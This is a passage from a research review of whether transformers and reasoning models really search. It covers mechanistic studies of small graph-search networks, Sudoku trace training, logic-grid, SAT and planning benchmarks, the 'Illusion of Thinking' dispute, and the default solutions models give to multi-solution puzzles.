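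To learn how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed their computation one input at a time. They changed each attention weight in the last layer, either to zero or to a large value, and marked that attention operation as important if the network's score for its answer fell by more than a set amount. Then they did the same for the earlier layers. They used activation patching to find which input nodes and positions each important operation depended on. Finally, they linked these operations from the first layer to the last to diagram how information about particular nodes had reached the answer.

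The diagrams showed an algorithm close to path doubling, which the researchers call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that the node can reach or that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies the set stored for a node at the edge of this range and merges the two sets, which can at most double the set's size. The researchers counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges ran along the correct path. They tested 2,000 inputs, and path merging explained almost all of them for the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in a network with random weights.

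This is unusually direct evidence that a transformer can learn to search internally without being trained on any search steps. It is weaker evidence that the network does nothing else, because the method discards attention operations that fit neither merging nor a related kind of copying. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could contribute to the same answers.

The learned algorithm was also weaker than the ideal one. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although it had enough layers to go further. Many of its merges did not use the largest sets available at their layer. Training never required full doubling, so the network learned to look ahead about as far as its training problems needed. A tester who tried only lookaheads up to 14 would have concluded that it had a general method.

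As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero for eight-layer transformers trained on 236 million examples. Making the network bigger did not consistently help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training they needed to get past it was not clearly related to their size. Results were similar when the researchers wrote the graphs as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and when they used a design closer to that of current language models.

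### Learning to search with written steps

Writing out a depth-first search should make the task easier, because each pass then has to choose only one step. Saparov and colleagues gave their networks a graph and the list of nodes visited so far, and trained them to predict the next node. Three layers were enough at every size they tested, which agrees with the theory, but the networks still had more difficulty with larger graphs. Bigger networks needed fewer examples to learn the task, but each example required more computation, so there was no overall benefit. A second format, in which the network first selects a visited node and then names one of its unvisited neighbours, had the same problem.

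Ma and Sojoudi report a better result in an easier setting. They fixed the first layer of their two-layer network by hand and trained the second on a single graph with shuffled node names, using a trace that visits each branch in turn and returns from it. They proved that this training leads to correct depth-first search on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16-node graphs, they tested the network on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. It handled most states correctly early in training, but took about 500 times as long to learn those in which the current node also had an edge back to the node it came from. In those states both attention heads support going back, but the network has to learn to prefer an unvisited neighbour.

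Both experiments train the model to imitate correct steps, while reasoning models learn largely from whether their own attempts succeed. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses that kind of training on trees. In the first stage, on trees one level deep, the model learns to back up from a dead end before it learns to tell which branches it has already tried. In between, such a model would visibly backtrack without using its failures to avoid repeating them. This resembles the "wandering" exploration that Lu and colleagues describe in large models, although the analysis concerns a much simpler system.

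### Why training can favour a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses the star graph to argue that learning to predict the next token can prevent a model from learning to plan. When a model is trained to write out the whole path from the centre to the goal, it sees the correct earlier nodes before it predicts each new one. After the first step from the centre, only one edge leads onwards from each node, so the model can get nearly every token right by following edges, without using the goal. Only the first step requires lookahead, and once the model has learned to follow edges, training on the other tokens no longer helps it learn how to choose that step.

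Saparov and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking only for the first step. A star graph is still a limited test of search. Every node outside the centre has only one incoming edge, so a network that works backwards from the goal never has to choose between branches.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain a different shortcut in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. On new random graphs, the networks got almost every graph entirely right. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten in which every node is linked to every other, they got almost none right. More layers and different training settings did not fix this.

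To find out why, they analysed a simplified transformer that keeps the output of each layer separate instead of adding it to what came before. Let *A* be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 elsewhere. Then *A*ᵏ has a positive entry wherever a path of at most *k* edges connects two nodes. One attention layer multiplies its input by itself to determine which nodes exchange information, then multiplies by the input again to carry out the exchange, so it can turn *A* into *A*³. Each layer triples the distance covered, so *L* layers cover distances up to 3ᴸ.

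Ye and colleagues call this distance the network's capacity. They prove that some weights give correct answers on every graph in which no connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ edges apart, but that any network with non-negative weights fails on some graph with two connected nodes 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart. Trained networks with two and three layers were over 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

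The longest distance in a chain of ten nodes is nine, so a two-layer network has the capacity to solve the two-chain problem, and its failure must come from training. Ye and colleagues show that the weights of the simplified network divide into two parts. One multiplies *A* and spreads information only along edges. The other uses only each node's degree, the number of edges it has, and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have high degrees. This is often right on typical random graphs, because high-degree nodes tend to belong to the same large component.

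If a connected pair is further apart than the network's capacity, multiplication within the available layers cannot produce the correct answer, "connected", so training can reduce the error only by strengthening the degree rule. Unconnected pairs have the opposite effect, because the degree rule wrongly links some of them. If most training graphs are within capacity, the path-following part already gets the connected pairs right, so the degree rule adds little and training shrinks it towards zero because of its mistakes. If many are beyond capacity, training strengthens the degree rule overall.

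This argument implies that removing graphs beyond the network's capacity from the training data should help. When Ye and colleagues removed them, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to solve the two-chain problem. Keeping a small share of them did no harm, but making the training graphs too easy stopped the networks from generalising to longer distances.

The degree rule is a shallow heuristic. It usually gives the same answer as the search algorithm on random graphs, so detecting its use required cases where their answers differ, such as the two chains.

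Saparov's naive graphs contained too few problems that required looking far ahead, and Ye's random graphs contained too many that required looking further than the network could, so training on either failed to produce a correct algorithm. In both experiments the network could represent such an algorithm, and it learned one when the training data was better.

Some graph problems can be solved correctly without search. Roy and Saparov trained transformers on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph, which was not included in the prompt. Each pair was labeled by whether a path leads from the first node to the second, and the networks were tested on pairs left out of training. They reached nearly 100% accuracy on grids in which every edge points right or up. In such a grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so a network that has learned each node's coordinates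 only has to compare them. For example, a path leads from column 1, row 2 to column 3, row 3, but not to column 2, row 1, because the row number decreases.

No such simple map exists for a collection of separate chains, and the networks did worse on them. With ten chains, test accuracy was about 60% on 50 nodes, 80% on 100 nodes and close to 100% from 200 nodes upwards. Longer chains helped because they supplied more examples of connected pairs. Larger networks improved the results on grids but not on chains. Roy and Saparov infer the use of coordinates from these successes and failures and did not look for it in the activations. Still, the grid results are a reminder that a model can reliably solve a path-finding problem, on pairs it has never seen, by using a sound rule that doesn't involve following a path.

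### Models trained on a solver's steps

Researchers can train a network on the written steps of a program that searches, instead of waiting for the network to discover search. Two projects from 2024 made this approach well known. Searchformer trained transformers on the steps of A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, and then on shorter traces that the transformers had generated. *Stream of Search*, by Gandhi and colleagues, turned whole searches into text, including the failed attempts, for a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Saparov and colleagues summarize *Stream of Search* and similar work as showing that transformers can learn to approximate a search algorithm, but with a gap in performance.

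Later work has focused on Sudoku, in which every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain each digit once. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer with 42 million weights. It solved 7.2% of puzzles when trained to fill the empty cells from top left to bottom right, and 87.18% when trained to fill them in the order chosen by a solver, which started with the easiest cells.

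The difficult part was choosing which cell to fill next. The model filled in the correct digit 99.02% of the time when the researchers supplied the solver's choice of cell at every step, and 94.23% of the time without this help. Keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised the share of solved puzzles to 94.21%. A program outside the network keeps track of these alternatives, so the improvement cannot count as search by the network itself.

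Shah and colleagues generated their training data with a solver that used seven deductive strategies and never guessed, and they removed all puzzles that these strategies could not solve. The data therefore contained no failed guesses, and the model had no way to withdraw a digit. They use "search" to mean scanning for a cell that is easy to fill. They also trained probes to read the set of digits still possible in each cell, and these sets matched the solver's candidate lists. The training text did not include those lists, so the network had learned to compute them without being given examples. But deduction needs candidate lists as much as search does, so finding them does not show that the network compares the consequences of different choices.

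Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, added guessing and backtracking. Their solver applies only the basic rules and guesses when these run out. Special tokens in the training text mark the level of the guess and any dead end, after which the solver backtracks. A model the same size as Shah's solved 98.9% of randomly generated puzzles.

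A rough calculation shows how much the ability to guess matters. Both groups used the same collection of three million puzzles for testing, and the seven strategies can solve about 1.9 million of them. Shah's model solved 87.18% of those and 67.16% of the whole collection, so it solved only about a third of the puzzles that the strategies cannot solve. By the same calculation, the model trained on trial and error solved about 98% of these harder puzzles. The two models also differ in how they encode moves and in the puzzles they trained on, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the models are only 12 points apart on the easier puzzles.

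So a transformer can learn to solve puzzles by written backtracking, but few of these puzzles require a deep search. Giannoulis and colleagues found that for about 99.8% of random Sudokus, one well-chosen guess is enough for the basic rules to fill the rest of the grid. They trained another version of the model that makes one guess and, if that fails, starts again with no memory of earlier attempts. It solved 99.8% of puzzles, more than the version with several levels of guessing, and half the time it needed only one or two guesses. A model that has learned to guess well and check the result can therefore do better on ordinary Sudoku than one trained on full depth-first search, so high accuracy on these puzzles does not show which method a model uses.

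Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, looked inside a similar network. They trained it on traces from a solver that applies the fewest-candidates-first rule when it has to guess and breaks ties at random. Tokens in the trace mark where each guess starts and where a branch fails. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Their probes identified the digit in a given cell with only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect from the middle layers onwards. The network thus organises its information by the groups to which the rules apply rather than by the cells that a person sees. This information is enough to list the candidates for an empty cell, since a digit is possible there if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box.

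Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested whether the network uses this information. In 300 states of a puzzle, they altered the activations as if the digit the network was about to write were already in the relevant row, column and box. When they did this in the middle layers, the network's first choice changed to a different placement in about 99% of cases. They also found 91 units in the last layer that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Switching off a cell's unit lowered the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 on average and barely affected other forced cells on the same board.

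This account of how the network makes a forced move is nearly complete, but it does not cover how the network chooses a guess, detects a contradiction or recovers from one. Recovery would be especially informative to study, because the digits from a failed branch remain in the text and the network has to ignore them. If the network returns to its earlier state, probes should stop finding those digits in their rows, columns and boxes as soon as the model marks the branch as failed. If the digits persist in the activations, the network must recover in some other way, or may be relying on the form of the trace.

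### From small models to large ones

The results for small models show that a transformer can search even though it only predicts the next token. A two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search by writing out the steps, and a six-layer one can learn to search a modest graph within a single forward pass. A large pretrained model has the capacity for both, but it may do neither on a given problem, since the same small architectures learned shortcuts when their training data favored them.

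Nobody has balanced a large language model's training text by lookahead, or removed the problems that exceed the model's depth. Most everyday questions need few steps, as most naive graphs do, but some need many more steps than one forward pass can provide. Ye's and Saparov's experiments suggest that this mixture should produce heuristics in some areas and more general procedures in others. If so, a model that searches on one type of puzzle may not search on another.

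Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not enable them to search robustly under standard training. Their evidence supports this for small networks that learn a single task from scratch. They suggest that a gradual curriculum might help, and the later successes of Ye and colleagues and of Ma and Sojoudi depend on carefully chosen training problems. Large reasoning models are pretrained on broad data and then learn from their own successful attempts, and none of these graph experiments reproduces that process. Ma and Sojoudi note that large models seem to search approximately, guided by heuristics, unlike the exact procedure in their proofs.

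The Sudoku models also learned their search procedure from a solver, and their tokens for a guess and a dead end had the same meaning in every training example. A pretrained model that writes "wait, that fails" has learned the phrase from many kinds of text, including text where it had no effect on what followed. Imitating a solver therefore shows that a transformer can learn to use such a marker to guide its search, but not that the marker has this role in a model trained differently. Experiments with models trained on deliberately wrong traces give more reason for this caution.

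Methods for finding the mechanism are also hard to transfer to larger models. For each input, Saparov's reconstruction needs as many forward passes as the number of layers, times the square of the number of tokens, times the number of input features tested. That is about 98,000 passes per feature for a six-layer network and 128 tokens, and 8 billion for an 80-layer model with a trace of 10,000 tokens. Researchers who study larger networks, including those that play chess and Sokoban, therefore have to decide in advance what to look for. The small models provide some candidates, such as sets of reachable states that grow from layer to layer. They also show that a network may store its options in a form quite unlike the list a person would write.

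## How accuracy and effort change as problems need more search

Researchers can choose the problems they give a large commercial model, even though they cannot choose its training data and usually cannot see its activations. In the basic experiment, they increase the amount of search a problem needs, keep its wording and length as constant as they can, and record the model's accuracy and the length of its trace. If the model searches in its trace, the trace should get longer as the number of dead ends increases. If it uses a shallow heuristic, there is no reason to expect this increase.

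### Measuring how much search a problem needs

The size of a puzzle is a poor measure of how much search it needs. In River Crossing, pairs of one actor and one agent have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds four people, two pairs can row across and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. Partners never separate, so no crossing breaks the rule. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings and no search. If the boat holds three, the pairs have to split up, and with five pairs very few sequences of crossings work.

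In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, both kinds of puzzle ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs. The puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat took the most tokens and had the lowest success rate.

For constraint puzzles, a better measure is the number of conflicts, the contradictions that force a solver program to backtrack. This count depends on the solver, so a puzzle without conflicts for one program may have several for another program or for a language model. On the five-entity puzzle worked through earlier, depth-first search hit a dead end when it filled the entities in name order, but not when it used the fewest-candidates-first rule.

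### Logic grid puzzles

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) graded 1,000 logic grid puzzles by the average number of conflicts over 32 runs of Z3, a widely used solver. Each puzzle has *N* houses and *M* attributes, such as the occupant's name and favourite drink, and clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house". The generator starts from a random solution, writes clues that describe it, and deletes clues as long as only one solution remains. Later work uses variants with several solutions, because the order in which a model searched can't be inferred from a single solution. The number of possible arrangements is (*N*!)ᴹ, so two grids with twelve cells can differ widely: three houses and four attributes give 1,296 arrangements, while four houses and three attributes give 13,824.

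Most models at the time rarely solved puzzles with more than 20 conflicts. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 97.2% on the puzzles with the fewest possible arrangements to 42.5% on those with the most. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write a long reasoning trace, fell from 84.7% to 1.0%. Making a model larger helped mainly on the easier puzzles.

Traces also tended to be longer on puzzles with more conflicts. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, trace length levelled off. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model searched by writing out its steps and had limited room to write. But puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have larger grids and more clues, so a model that wrote a fixed amount about each clue would show a similar trend. Comparing puzzles with the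 same grid size but different numbers of conflicts would distinguish between these explanations.

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model without a long trace, attempt each puzzle 128 times. It found the correct answer at least once for 69.1% of the puzzles, compared with 31.7% in a single attempt. In the second-hardest group, the figures were 49.0% and 2.5%. If every puzzle in that group had the same 2.5% chance on each attempt, 128 attempts would solve about

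1 − 0.975¹²⁸ ≈ 96%

of them. The model's successes were therefore concentrated on certain puzzles, and many of the others stayed out of reach however often it tried. Nor do repeated attempts amount to a search by the model. No attempt used what earlier ones had found out, and the researchers picked out the correct answers with the answer key. When they took a majority vote instead, accuracy rose only to about 38%.

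Newer models score close to the maximum on this test. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page lists a score of 97.3% for Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds 400 larger puzzles, the biggest with about 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements.

Their results on the original puzzles show how much an output limit can distort such tests. They allowed 4,096 tokens per answer. A small Qwen3 model trained to write long traces solved 27.5% of the puzzles and none in the two hardest groups, while a same-sized version trained to follow instructions directly solved 66.1% overall. At o1-preview's rate, 4,096 tokens would cover about ten conflicts, so the long-trace model's low score probably reflects the limit more than its ability to reason.

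Other puzzle sets remain difficult. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (March 2026), the best models solved 27.0% of the puzzles when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest effort setting as with no reasoning, but 35% of its requests at that setting failed before it returned an answer. Accuracy on these puzzles depends heavily on having a reasoning trace, which could be because the model searches in the trace or because any long trace gives it more computation.

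### Satisfiability near the hardest ratio

Researchers can use logical satisfiability problems to separate the effects of length and search. A 3-SAT formula has *N* variables, each true or false, and *L* clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₄ is false, or *x*₇ is true", and at least one must hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause.

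The difficulty of a random formula depends on its ratio of clauses to variables, α = *L*/*N*. At low ratios, many assignments work and a solver soon finds one, while at high ratios, contradictions appear after a few choices. Solvers backtrack most near α = 4.26, where solutions are rare and contradictions appear late. With 75 variables, raising α from 3.5 to 5.5 lengthens the formula steadily from about 263 clauses to 413, while the need for search rises and then falls. A model that searches should therefore write most, and probably fail most, near α = 4.26, whereas a model that only has trouble with long inputs should get steadily worse as α rises.

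*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports this test on 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Most models answered "satisfiable" at nearly every ratio, so they were highly accurate at low ratios and almost always wrong at high ones. GPT-5 gave that answer less often as the ratio rose, but the decline came at higher ratios and was more gradual than the actual decline in satisfiable problems.

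In the prompt, Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how many choices they had tried, and the reported counts did not peak near 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not search as a solver does. But a model may make up such a count, so the length of the actual traces would have been better evidence.

Their more informative experiment used pairs of formulas. Each pair contained an unsatisfiable formula and a copy made satisfiable by one small change, such as turning "*x*₄ is true" into "*x*₄ is false" in one clause. A model scored only if it classified both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero, and random guessing gives a pair score of 25%. The two formulas have almost the same surface features, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting clauses or variables.

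GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of its runs with 50 finished in time. Models without reasoning training generally scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. GPT-5 remained strong up to 50 variables on 2-SAT, where each clause has two conditions and a solver doesn't need trial and error. The number of variables alone therefore cannot explain its decline on 3-SAT.

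These results are evidence against the use of simple surface cues, and the many time-outs suggest that GPT-5 did not just guess quickly. But a model could get a high pair score without a complete search. It could try some assignments, answer "satisfiable" if one works, and otherwise answer "unsatisfiable" without ruling out the rest.

### Planning with disguised names

Researchers can change the wording of a planning problem without changing the search it requires. If they replace every action and object name with a random string, an ordinary planning program needs the same steps to solve it. A language model that relies on retrieval should become much less accurate, as Kambhampati's group found with GPT-4.

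In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test on 360 new problems from eight domains. The problems were far harder than the usual ones. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
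| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a leading planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer problems. Its traces show that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, without any familiar words. Recognition does not explain the small drop, because the number of problems solved fell by seven both in those four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

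This is strong evidence that the best models no longer depend on familiar names, but weaker evidence that they search, because a model can also retrieve a strategy that fits a problem's structure. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up. That method always works without reaching a dead end, even if the plan runs to hundreds of steps. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. These results suggest good general strategies more than thorough search.

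Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a related pattern among small open models with up to 27 billion weights. Larger models with longer traces were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but hardly better at judging whether a state was reachable or which facts must become true in every successful plan. The last two judgments depend more directly on search because they are about the whole space of possibilities.

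Huang and colleagues then told the models to keep files listing states still to explore, states visited and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall than with an ordinary trace. So poor record-keeping was probably not the only obstacle, although the models may have used the files badly.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, came from Apple and tested reasoning models on River Crossing, Blocks World, Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places. The researchers increased the size of each puzzle and collected 25 answers per size. Reasoning models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts at medium sizes, but beyond some size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Just before that point,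 the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two main objections to the Apple study. River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so writing out the solution to a large puzzle can exceed the output limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though the test included only a few trials.

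The first objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version. The second explains less, because Lawsen estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short because they wrongly predicted that the full answers would not fit. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed most of the pressure on length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still started failing at about eight disks.

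Tower of Hanoi is in any case a poor test of search, because its standard form has a known procedure. On every other turn the solver moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and in between it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. There is nothing to explore. A model that knows the procedure and makes each move correctly with probability *p* finishes with probability

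*p*^(2ⁿ − 1).

If *p* is 0.99, this is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A constant error rate therefore produces a steep drop in accuracy as disks are added. Shojaee and colleagues also put the procedure in the prompt and found no improvement on Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy for the same two puzzles and uses them to test execution. Experiments that change the written reasoning on modified versions of Tower of Hanoi come closer to testing search.

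Apple's River Crossing results are more informative about search. The models it tested mostly failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes only 11 crossings, although they could complete 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing, which would fit the idea that the models retrieve solutions rather than search for them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed this way.

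Bubeck said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but he gave no figures, and he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' re-test used an older model, so it cannot show whether he is right. In the same article, Kambhampati interprets the collapse Apple reported as the limit of what training has prepared a model for, and expects newer models to extend that limit. If so, the collapse should return on larger or less familiar puzzles. If a training quirk caused it instead, newer models should keep writing longer traces until they reach their output limit. A re-test would need puzzles that stay solvable as the search grows, which rules out River Crossing with three seats beyond five pairs.

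### Trace length as a measure of difficulty

Many of these studies treat a longer trace as a sign of more search. The GPT-5 figures in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) show where this assumption fails. Each cell below gives the average number of tokens and, in brackets, how many of five puzzles the model solved.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
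| Keen | 2,319 (5) | 5,098 (5) | 13,840 (5) | 40,030 (0) |
| Tents | 3,165 (5) | 7,403 (5) | 13,975 (5) | 22,825 (0) |
| Mosaic | 1,206 (5) | 3,708 (5) | 21,926 (4) | 8,904 (0) |
| Galaxies | 8,991 (5) | 21,186 (2) | 17,833 (0) | 5,402 (0) |

GPT-5 wrote more as these puzzles got harder, while it was still solving most of them. Once it failed, its output kept growing on some puzzles but shrank on others, so the drop that Apple reported also occurred in GPT-5 on some puzzles. This does not contradict Bubeck, who had later models in mind.

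Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, studied a case in which they knew exactly how much search each problem needed. They trained a transformer with about 380 million weights, starting from random values, on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, together with the steps of the A* algorithm. A* repeatedly expands the discovered cell *n* with the lowest value of

*g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

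where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the steps left to the goal. The training text recorded every cell that A* discovered or expanded, so its length was proportional to the work A* had done.

On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as A*'s. On mazes from a generator that builds them differently, the trace lengths no longer followed A*'s at all. The model solved five of 100 grids with no walls, where almost any route towards the goal works. On some of the easiest of these grids, it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

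Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that the apparent adjustment to difficulty comes from approximate recall. Their experiment shows that a model can match a search program's effort on familiar problems without having learned the program. However, the model was small and learned only by imitation, so large reasoning models may behave differently. Most of its traces on the unfamiliar grids also ended in failure, and a failed search can have any length.

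Corrêa and colleagues' results for a much stronger model point in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more when the names were random, although the problems needed no more search. It may have spent the extra tokens working out what the strings meant. Or the names may have helped it choose promising actions, so that without them it had to explore more. We can't tell which from the number of tokens. A model can also keep writing after it has found the solution. On easy puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues saw that the correct solution often appeared early in the trace, followed by further wrong ones.

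### From achievement to mechanism

When a language model solves a hard problem, a separate program may have done the searching. Skaisgiris and colleagues had a model translate each logic grid puzzle into a formal description, which a conventional solver then used to search for a solution. If the solver found no solution or several, the model revised its translation. On the hardest group of the original puzzles, the smallest Qwen3 model solved none on its own and 51.5% with the solver.

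The division is less obvious when the model writes the program itself. Lawsen's 15-disk result shows that models can write a correct procedure for Tower of Hanoi, but a computer carried it out. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) had models write Python programs that solve whole families of planning problems, and the programs sometimes worked better when the problems used meaningless symbols. This is evidence against models relying on the meanings of words, but a model may write a program by a different method from the one the program uses to find a plan. Tests of a model's own search therefore have to exclude tools, as Corrêa and colleagues did.

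The same caution applies to the largest successes. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that leading systems often work because ordinary software guides and checks their output, a point Mitchell also made. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on the proof checker Lean, which does part of the search whenever it rejects a draft. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem is clearer evidence of what a model can do by itself, because according to Bubeck the model reasoned without a proof checker. It shows that the model can do more than repeat published solutions.

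The finished proof doesn't show how the model chose its steps, because it contains only the steps that succeeded. The model may have explored many approaches in its traces, or training may have made it so good at proposing steps that it needed few attempts. Nwadike and colleagues argue more generally that a correct answer gives little information about the process behind it, and they recommend evaluating the intermediate steps as well.

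## Predicting which of several correct answers a model gives

When a puzzle has several solutions, different solving procedures may find different solutions first. A researcher can work out in advance which solution each procedure would find first, then check which procedure a model's answers match.

To apply this idea, Hou and Tang wrote 72 puzzles like the one worked through at the start, each with exactly two, four or six solutions. They also removed clues from 48 of ZebraLogic's logic grid puzzles until two, three or four solutions remained. They tested four models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in two sizes, with roughly 20 and 120 billion weights. They told the models that any solution was acceptable and had each model answer each puzzle 32 times.

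### Default solutions

When a puzzle had several solutions, each model tended to repeat one of them. A model's default solution is its most frequent valid answer to a puzzle. On two-solution puzzles, the default made up 78 to 88% of a model's valid answers. Random choice would give about 57%, slightly more than half because one solution usually comes out ahead by chance. On six-solution puzzles, the default made up 58 to 72%, against 26% for random choice. Models also tended to share defaults. Any two of the three smaller models had the same default on 63 to 81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two chose at random.

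Leading commercial models have strong defaults too. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 small puzzles of five kinds to 104 people, and 100 times each to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured variety on a scale from 0 (always the same solution) to 1 (all solutions equally often). People averaged 0.82 and the models 0.29 to 0.48. On a Sudoku task that asked only for a cell where a given digit could legally go, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02.

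Giving a model more attempts does little to produce other correct solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol colour 128 graphs eight times each. All 1,024 colourings were valid, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Even after 512 attempts per problem, many known solutions had not appeared.

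A default answer is not in itself evidence of search. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always answers "Monarch" when asked to choose a random popular butterfly, which requires no search. Training can also produce defaults without any search. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards all correct answers equally. If the model happens to produce one solution slightly more often, training reinforces that solution more, making it more frequent still. When they trained a small Qwen model this way, the variety of its correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

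However, a model can develop a default without reinforcement learning. Hou and Tang tested another model, Olmo 3 7B Think, at three stages of its training. After it had learned only from example answers, its most frequent solution already made up 64% of its valid answers. This share was 70% both before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The models give their defaults even though they can usually find other solutions. Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution and checked whether the model found it. In the puzzle worked through at the start, for example, adding "E1 is in V3" rules out the solution that begins with V1. The three smaller models found the remaining solution 95 to 100% of the time on average, including solutions that they gave in only 4 to 10% of their answers without the added fact. On the logic grid puzzles, the success rate was 77 to 100%. An added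 fact also makes the puzzle easier, so these results do not show that the models had considered the rarer solutions when several were possible.

### Eight search procedures

Hou and Tang then asked which solution becomes the default. They wrote eight procedures, each of which returns the first complete solution it reaches. Seven are depth-first searches that try an entity's values in the order in which the prompt lists them. They differ only in which entity they fill next:

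- Name order fills E1 to E5 in turn.
- Listing order follows the order in which the prompt gives the facts about each entity.
- Static fewest-candidates-first, which counts only once, has two versions: one breaks ties by name and the other by listing order.
- Dynamic fewest-candidates-first, which recounts as it goes, has the same two versions.
- Query first starts with the entity that the prompt asks about, then follows name order.

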